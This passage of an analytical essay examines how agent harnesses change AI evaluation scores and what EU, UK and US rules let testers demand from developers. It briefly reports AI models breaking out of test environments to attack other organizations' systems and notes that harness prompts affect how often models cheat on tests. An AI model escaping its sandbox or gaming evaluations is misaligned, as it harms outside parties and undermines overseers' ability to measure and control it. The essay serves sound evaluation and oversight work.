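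On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks with an eight-hour limit, Astra did best in PI, a lean harness with four tools. Opus 5 solved 30% of the tasks in PI and 57% in OpenHands. One reason was that PI puts no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block an agent until the attempt runs out of time. Astra set its own limits on more than half of its commands, while 34 PI runs across two of the benchmarks got stuck this way. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so small differences in their scores may be chance, but Opus 5's 27-point gap amounts to 17 of the 63 tasks.

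*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) found much less variation between harnesses in November. The researchers gave 12 models 100 everyday tasks, such as picking a restaurant from conflicting records, in five harnesses. Average scores by harness ranged only from 42.9% (Claude Code) to 45.2% (OpenClaw), and the choice of model explained about 96% of the variation in scores. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, though it led the next harness by only 0.01 points. Some models' scores varied much more between harnesses. Muse Wonder Full scored 56.0% in PI and 38.1% in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7% in Codex and 55.4% in Claude Code.

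The scoring rules also affected Codex's ranking. Many tasks required the agent to name the files it had relied on, and Codex agents often didn't. When Koc and colleagues rescored the same answers without the criteria on sources and outdated information, Codex went from fourth place to first.

A harness made for a particular test can still greatly raise a model's score. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and came close to a perfect score with a custom-built adapter.

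| Source | Model | Test | Gap between weakest and strongest setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, cited by Starace | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-Bench Verified | 29 points |
| Starace | Claude Opus 4.7 | GAIA, harder questions | 28 points |
| Starace | GPT-5.5 | GAIA, harder questions | 6 points |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Terminal-Bench 4 | 27 points |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench 4 | 11 points |
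| Koc and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Everyday tasks | 10 points |
| Buntz | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | More than 30 points |

### How the findings fit together

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. METR compared competent harnesses with one another, whereas Pimpale and colleagues compared little elicitation effort with a lot. Replacing a bad setup with a decent one can add 30 points, but then switching to the developer's own may add 3 or none. METR's result therefore shows only that by 2026 its harnesses were good enough for those tasks, not that elicitation is unimportant.

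Task length matters because compaction does nothing until the record is nearly full. In the study by Koc and colleagues, the median run took between one and three minutes, so the harness had little to manage. Even on Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues found that one harness running Kimi K3 condensed the record in only 1 of 63 tasks. OpenAI's networks and UK AISI's 32-step attack involve much longer records. OpenAI and METR could therefore both be right when OpenAI says that a harness without compaction holds GPT-5.5 back on a simulated network and METR reports that Codex gave GPT-5 no advantage on software tasks.

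OpenAI's claim is also about GPT-5.5 and "certain models", whereas METR tested GPT-5, which came out eight months before GPT-5.5. Developers increasingly train models for long runs. Salle and colleagues report that the company Cursor has its coding model practice summarizing its own work during training. A model trained this way may gain more from compaction than GPT-5 did. UK AISI also found that newer models make better use of large budgets in the same kind of harness.

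The evidence is mixed on whether harnesses matter less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that the advantage of elaborate harnesses over a minimal one on SWE-Bench Verified shrinks as models get stronger, though some models were too weak to benefit from a complex harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) covers ten models in seven harnesses. Better models varied less between harnesses on one measure, which apparently counted tasks that were at least 80% right (a correlation of −0.73), but this pattern disappeared when only full marks counted (+0.16). Starace predicted before running the tests that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness, but the strongest of the three Claude models was the most sensitive on GAIA's harder questions. Testers cannot safely assume that the next model will be good enough to make the harness irrelevant.

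When the harness changes, model rankings tend to hold up better than scores. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the harness made absolute scores hard to predict but left the order of the models stable. This is expected when models differ widely in ability, because a 10-point shift rarely closes a 40-point gap. The order is not stable when models are nearly equal. On Terminal-Bench 4, Opus 5 beat Astra by 8 points in OpenHands and lost to it by 30 in PI. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model.

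Government testers need both comparisons between models and absolute scores. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was well behind the US leaders when all of them ran in the same agent, and a comparison like that usually holds when the harness changes. Absolute scores, which determine whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, are less stable, so an extra run in the developer's harness is most useful for them.

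### Who decides what counts as full effort

OpenAI has a strong argument for its request when testers want to find out what a model can do. OpenAI has worked with the model for months, while a tester may have a week. In 2024, a few pages from OpenAI on o1's tool calls might have saved the two institutes a good deal of trouble. Customers and attackers can also use Codex, so a model that succeeds with it has succeeded in a realistic setup. A capability score is the highest result across runs, so an extra run with Codex cannot lower it.

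OpenAI's incentives are also less worrying here than they might seem. A company that wanted its model to look safe would prefer testers to use a clumsy harness. Running Codex will, if it changes the results at all, make OpenAI's models look more capable and so more dangerous, although high scores also help to sell models.

The extra run takes time, however. METR says that a time horizon measurement involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks. UK AISI had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a tester has time for only one thorough round of tests, a full run in Codex replaces work on its own harness, and what was meant as a minimum becomes the whole test. The developer's choice of harness can then lower the result, which OpenAI's wording is meant to avoid.

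OpenAI also gains a subtler kind of power by defining what counts as full effort. Suppose that a tester runs Codex, follows all of OpenAI's guidance and gets a score below the danger threshold. OpenAI can then say, accurately, that an independent body elicited the model as recommended. But OpenAI's own testing has gone beyond Codex. In GPT-5.5's system card, OpenAI describes a test of vulnerability research that used a special harness able to pursue many lines of investigation in parallel over long periods. The card lists two versions of the model as what OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI for cyber capability tests, and does not mention giving them that harness. In July's GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warned that more work on the harness could bring out behavior that neither its own tests nor its partners' had shown.

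A tester can check whether OpenAI's tips raise the score, but not whether OpenAI has shared all its useful tips. If none of them raises the score, the tester can't tell whether its own setup was already good or OpenAI withheld the useful ones. OpenAI may have ordinary reasons for withholding a technique, such as keeping competitors from copying it. Its 2025 assurance to METR covered only techniques that help "drastically", so it did not rule out withholding less effective ones.

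OpenAI's suggestion for comparisons is harder to defend. It names Codex as an example of an open-source harness that testers could use as the shared setup for comparing coding agents from different companies. Koc and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.7 points on their everyday tasks when both ran in Codex, but lost by 7.6 points when both ran in Claude Code. Either company could therefore win the comparison by supplying the harness. A tester comparing rivals should use a harness that neither of them built, or run both models in both companies' harnesses and publish all four scores. OpenAI's guidance allows the second option, since it also accepts a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance.

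The argument for a floor also fails for tests of how a model tends to behave, which OpenAI left out of the guidance. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes what OpenAI found in preliminary experiments after its models broke out of their test environment and into other organizations' systems in July 2026. The measured tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than 100-fold in some cases when OpenAI replaced its research setup with its production harness and system prompt. This is good news for customers if it holds up. But a tester who ran only the production harness would report a far safer model than one who ran the research setup, although the weights were the same. In such tests, the worst result is the informative one, and the tester needs to know which setup the developer's own staff use.

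METR noted that a harness's prompts and the wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a Codex setup guide written for outside assessors. It published its cheating comparison for its own ReAct harness and gave no separate score for Codex. Its estimate for the model depended heavily on how it counted cheating, so two harnesses could produce very different capability scores for reasons unrelated to skill.

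### Running both harnesses and publishing the gap

Testers would do best to run both their own harness and the developer's on the same tasks and publish both scores. If a model scores 40% in the tester's harness and 55% in Codex, it can do at least 55% of the tasks. The gap also suggests that the tester's harness suits the model badly, so earlier scores for similar models may be too low. If the model scores higher in the tester's harness, as GPT-5 may have in METR's, the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's work. Similar scores are mildly reassuring, though both harnesses could lack something the model needs.

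A small comparison gives only weak evidence about which harness is better. On 40 tasks, a 10-point gap is a net difference of four tasks, as when five tasks succeed only in Codex and one only in the tester's harness. If the harnesses were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. Repeating each task several times would help. A tester with only a week could run both harnesses on a sample of tasks chosen in advance, then use whichever does better for the rest, much as METR does with its development set.

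Testers could also look for withheld techniques by comparing scores with OpenAI. OpenAI would run a set of public tasks in its best internal setup and share the score, and the tester would run the same tasks using everything it had received. A much lower tester score would be evidence that something was missing. This works only if OpenAI uses its best setup and reports the result honestly, but a score is more specific than a vague assurance, and later events could contradict it. For example, if customers got much higher scores soon after release, OpenAI would have to explain the difference.

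OpenAI publishes the Codex command-line program and the software for building on it as open source, so a tester can read every prompt, change the compaction threshold or remove an instruction that gets in the way. Model access and OpenAI's managed services are separate from this code, and the tester cannot inspect what happens on the company's servers. Compaction itself could happen there, and Salle and colleagues note that Anthropic already offers it as a service on its own servers.

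OpenAI also updates Codex, as it did alongside GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If a tester ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex in July and Astra after the update, the difference in scores would include the improvement in Codex. The tester would have to record the exact version of Codex and rerun the older model in the new version, as METR did when it changed its own software.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. OpenAI wants test reports to describe the harness, the budget and the elicitation methods, subject to security and confidentiality, and it hopes that government standards will require this. In the post, it does not commit to publishing the guidance it gives testers. METR listed the Codex setup guide among the materials it received for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers know that OpenAI gave advice but not what the advice was. Some guidance may need to stay private, particularly on eliciting hacking skills.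 A tester could still publish the date it received the guidance and its scores before and after applying it, without revealing the contents.

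## Laws and standards on what developers must give testers

OpenAI wants government standards to require evaluators to describe their harness, budget and elicitation methods. The EU's rules already go further. The European Commission can demand documents and model access from a developer and fine it for refusing, and a code of practice lists what developers should give outside evaluators. Britain and the United States still rely on developers' consent, though politicians in both countries are considering stronger measures.

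Rules can help testers by giving them access to the model or by letting them verify what the developer says. Many rules only require written disclosure. This is useful, but a tester who has only a document may be unable to check it, as METR found with OpenAI's answers in 2025.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, keeps its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would come under these rules, according to their statement in the *Safety & Security Chapter* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a website about the Act. Developers' duties began on August 2, 2025. The Commission could start enforcing them a year later, according to the institute's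 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the technical documentation that developers must keep, plus any further information it needs to judge whether a company is complying. Each request must mention the fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answers, and the company remains responsible even if its lawyers reply for it.

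The threat of fines makes false assertions more costly for developers, but it doesn't make their assertions checkable. It may also discourage narrow wording, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR, which covered only techniques that help "drastically". If the Commission asked for every technique that helps, the same answer could count as incomplete.

The required documentation appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, a copy of the Act's list. These items bear on testing:

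- the format of the model's inputs and outputs, and the instructions, infrastructure and tools that others need to build it into their own systems
- for systemic-risk models, the developer's evaluation strategies and results, with its criteria, metrics and method for finding limitations
- for the same models, "where applicable", any internal or outside adversarial testing
- also "where applicable", a description of the system architecture that explains how the software components feed into each other

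The first item would probably have covered the tool-call format that gave the two institutes so much trouble with o1. The last might cover a harness, but a company could argue that a harness it uses only internally is not part of the model. The annex does not mention elicitation. All of this goes to the Commission, so a tester in London or Washington would see it only if the developer or the Commission chose to share it.

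Article 92 of the EU AI Act provides for access to the model itself. The AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models, may evaluate a model when documents have not shown whether its developer is complying with the Act. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

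How far the access can reach depends on the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, 2026. The Commission may ask for:

- the ordinary programming interface, the source code, the weights and the servers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have
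- minimum speed and capacity, so that a limit on requests doesn't make a test impractical

The developer must also make sure no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation. UK AISI received a faulty version of GPT-5.5 and had no way to insist on a corrected one. Under a Commission decision, OpenAI would have had to provide working access by a deadline or risk a fine.

This regulation lets testers verify which model is answering, since they can access the weights and the hosting servers. Access like an employee's would presumably also include internal harnesses, such as the one OpenAI used to test GPT-5.5 on vulnerability research, although the regulation doesn't mention harnesses.

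The Commission still needs people who can use this access, because weights and source code are of limited help to a team without years of experience eliciting models' capabilities. In a July 2025 statement, the experts who led the drafting urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They cited UK AISI as the model for hiring and noted that it doesn't even have regulation to enforce.

Outside experts could fill the gap, but the independence rules complicate this. The Commission must consider any contract an expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR has worked under agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. That would not automatically exclude it, but the most experienced evaluators are the most likely to have such contracts.

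Article 92 is also a power to investigate, and it sets no schedule of routine tests before release. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if it has preliminary evidence that the developer broke the Act. It is unclear whether the AI Office has used any of these powers yet. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the Commission to announce a request for access or publish its findings, so outsiders might not hear of the first case.

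### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) provides for routine outside testing of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models before release, and to give the evaluators roughly what the company's own evaluation teams get. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show that it complies with the EU AI Act in some other way.

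| Subject | What signatories agree to provide | How the code qualifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning, and numbers from inside the model | "As appropriate", with security measures |
| Information | The system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results | As appropriate to the risk and the method |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyze the tests | Gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most cases |
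| Elicitation support | Computing budget for long runs and repeats, and engineering help to find bugs and refusals that lower scores | "Adequate" |

The last row describes most of what o1's testers lacked. The 20 business days are at least four times as long as UK AISI had to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The code does not say that developers must hand over their harnesses, but a signatory that withheld all information about its product's harness would find its commitment on evaluations hard to meet. Evaluations have to match the elicitation that a realistic misuser could manage, and also the way people are likely to use the model, with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". This standard covers outside evaluations as well as the company's own, and outside evaluators can hardly build an equivalent of a harness they know nothing about.

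A signatory can skip the outside test if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Otherwise the developer picks the evaluator. The code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free to reach its own conclusions. METR had that freedom when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but OpenAI had the right to block publication. The code asks signatories to let evaluators control the publication of their findings, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow.

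Before release, the signatory sends the AI Office a report on the model, which must include the system prompt, an account of how testers elicited the model, a description of the access that outside evaluators had, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples give a reader a fair chance of noticing a common fault. In UK AISI's transcript study, one model refused in about 30% of its attempts, so five random transcripts would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of including at least one refusal. For a fault in 5% of attempts, the chance is only 23%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, which makes this one of the few reporting duties that lets a regulator check a score.

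The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary where necessary, and they can remove commercially sensitive information.

Signatories agree that, after release, they will give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the written reasoning of both where it exists. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. An evaluator with these terms would be in a stronger position than METR was with OpenAI, but the access comes too late to influence the release.

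### Three levels of access

Much of the code depends on what "adequate" and "appropriate" mean. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, "whether through best practices, the state of the art, or other more innovative" methods. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, one for each of these three categories of method.

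| | AL1, "best practice" | AL2, "state of the art" | AL3, "more innovative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |
| Model access | Queries, versions without safeguards, written reasoning | Also custom training, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Also full view of the model's internals and direct use of the filters |
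| Deployment configuration | System prompt and affordances (permissions, tools, harnesses) | Also settings for tools and data connections, and sampling settings | Also the architecture of the harness |
| Developer's own test results | Assertions about them | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

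The row on deployment configuration matters most for agent tests, because AL3 is the only level at which a tester learns how the harness builds its prompts and manages the loop.

Developers have already published some of the material that the proposal places at the higher levels, such as DeepSeek's sampling settings for V4 Pro and the code of OpenAI's Codex. The table's order therefore fits internal research harnesses better than harnesses that developers sell or give away.

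The levels also differ in how much a tester can verify. AL1 includes only assertions about the developer's internal tests, whereas a tester at AL3 can read the transcripts and disagree with the developer's interpretation of them.

I think AL2 would help testers most through custom training, because a tester who can train the model further can remove refusals without asking for a less restricted version. Word probabilities help in a narrower way. If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly half the time, a tester who can only ask the question has to repeat it 100 times to estimate that rate with a standard error of 5 points, whereas a tester with the probabilities can get the rate from one reply. This doesn't work well when the model reasons at length before answering, and it is of little use for a hundred-turn attack on a network.

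The proposal's reading of the code has a weak point. The glossary lists three routes to the same end, not three grades from which a company may choose, and the test is whether the access is suitable for assessing the risk. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that best practice or even the state of the art may not be enough to comply, and that the code leaves room for disagreement. "Best practice" is also circular, because the code defines it as what developers themselves accept. If all of them gave testers one week, a company could claim that a week was best practice, despite the example of 20 business days.

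The levels are also ordered from less information to more, which suits capability tests. Anyone reporting a safeguard result at AL3 would need to describe carefully what the tester knew.

### Trade secrets and security

Charnock and colleagues take companies' objections seriously. A malicious evaluator could use an unprotected model to plan a cyberattack. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Harness designs can be trade secrets, and attackers could exploit some of the details if they leaked.

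Their answer is to borrow protections from other industries that open their systems to inspectors:

- The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the tester works through a controlled interface or on site.
- Temporary accounts expire automatically and give each evaluator only what the job requires.
- Audit trails record which files the evaluator opened and what it did.
- Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and the most sensitive documents stay in a supervised reading room.
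- Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, could let a tester run an analysis without seeing the underlying data.

On this basis, Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier developers. The conclusion is reasonable for closed models because most of these protections are ordinary commercial practice. Enclaves are the exception because they still need to become more efficient for large computations. Developers also need staff to run all this, so they suggest that each developer appoint one person as a liaison.

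Two of the protections can make testers less independent. A non-disclosure agreement can give the developer a say in what the tester publishes, as METR's did. An audit trail protects the company's secrets, but it may also show the company the tester's private tasks, which it could then train on. EU rules favor the tester on this point. Signatories to the code may not store or analyze the inputs and outputs of outside tests without permission, and the Commission can order a developer to switch off logging. A tester without access to the servers has to take the developer's word that it hasn't stored or analyzed the data without permission.

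Charnock and colleagues also argue that extra information loses value when the tester has little time. This is true of training data and long transcripts, but brief technical guidance becomes more useful when time is short, because it can save a tester with one week from spending three days working out a tool-call format.

### Voluntary access in Britain and the United States

UK AISI relies on developers' voluntary cooperation for much of what the EU's code lists. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament on July 8, 2026 that the institute already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He defended the voluntary system but said legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. As of August 6, the government had not committed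 to a law.

The pressure for a statutory right of access came from the summer's incidents, in which models under test attacked real systems. The incidents show that agents can be dangerous, which is a reason to test them. But some happened in UK AISI's own tests, which makes them an odd argument for a right of access and shows that a statute would also need to put duties on the tester.

As eWeek points out, a statute would have to define whether the test covers only the base model or an agent with tools, credentials and network access. If the law entitled UK AISI only to "the model", a developer could comply in full and still leave the institute to guess the tool format, as in 2024.

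On October 12, 2026, UK AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry to develop them. The document is only advice. But if UK AISI persuades the main companies to adopt a practice on giving testers access, that practice could become part of what is expected under the EU's code, which defines best practice by what developers accept.

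In the United States, the voluntary scheme that President Trump ordered in June would give the government up to 30 days with some models. That maximum is about 21 business days, close to the minimum in the EU's example.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals in Congress, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, has the strongest provision on access because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike outside testers, these evaluators could see which harness the company's own researchers use, and so might find out whether the company had withheld its best techniques. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require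 approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would give developers a strong reason to help testers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

### Guidance for the testers themselves

Standards bodies mostly issue guidance for evaluators, not developers, on how to run and report tests. This guidance can make findings easier to check, but it doesn't give anyone access to a model.

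NIST argues in its guidance AI 800-3 that evaluators get more statistically valid results when they explicitly adopt a statistical model for the analysis. CAISI did this when it ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because it published the formula, readers can see that the harness is missing from it and judge the ranking accordingly.

NIST's draft guide SP 2400-801 covers tests of uplift, meaning how much AI helps people do a task. Participants use the model through whatever software the tester gives them, so awkward software could make the model look less helpful than it is. The US center has also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for analyzing data without exposing it. Such tools might eventually ease the dispute over trade secrets.

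The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose guide for outside evaluators recommends elicitation experiments, has also tried out testing methods. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes agent tests by participants from eight countries and the European Commission, and does not list the United States among them. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led a strand on cybersecurity.

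For the fraud and leakage tests, the network wrote one simple harness and used it for both a closed-weight and an open-weight model. The harness gave the agent simulated tools and prompted it to plan before each tool call and reflect afterward. The network sampled or wrote 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, and translated them from English into eight other languages. Using one harness suited the network's purpose, because it was more interested in testing methods than in the models' capabilities.

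Seah and colleagues also published their scoring rules, which show how a harness fault can lower an agent's safety score. Human reviewers marked a run "NA" when a technical failure made it impossible to judge whether the agent would have acted safely. The pass rate is the number of passes divided by the total number of tasks, including those marked "NA". If an agent passes 60 of the 79 fraud tasks, fails 9 and is marked "NA" on 10, its pass rate is 76%, although it behaved safely in 87% of the runs that could be judged. On tasks where the user's request was ambiguous, an agent that could not call its tools counted as having failed. Under such rules, o1's faulty tool calls would have made it look less safe as well as less capable.
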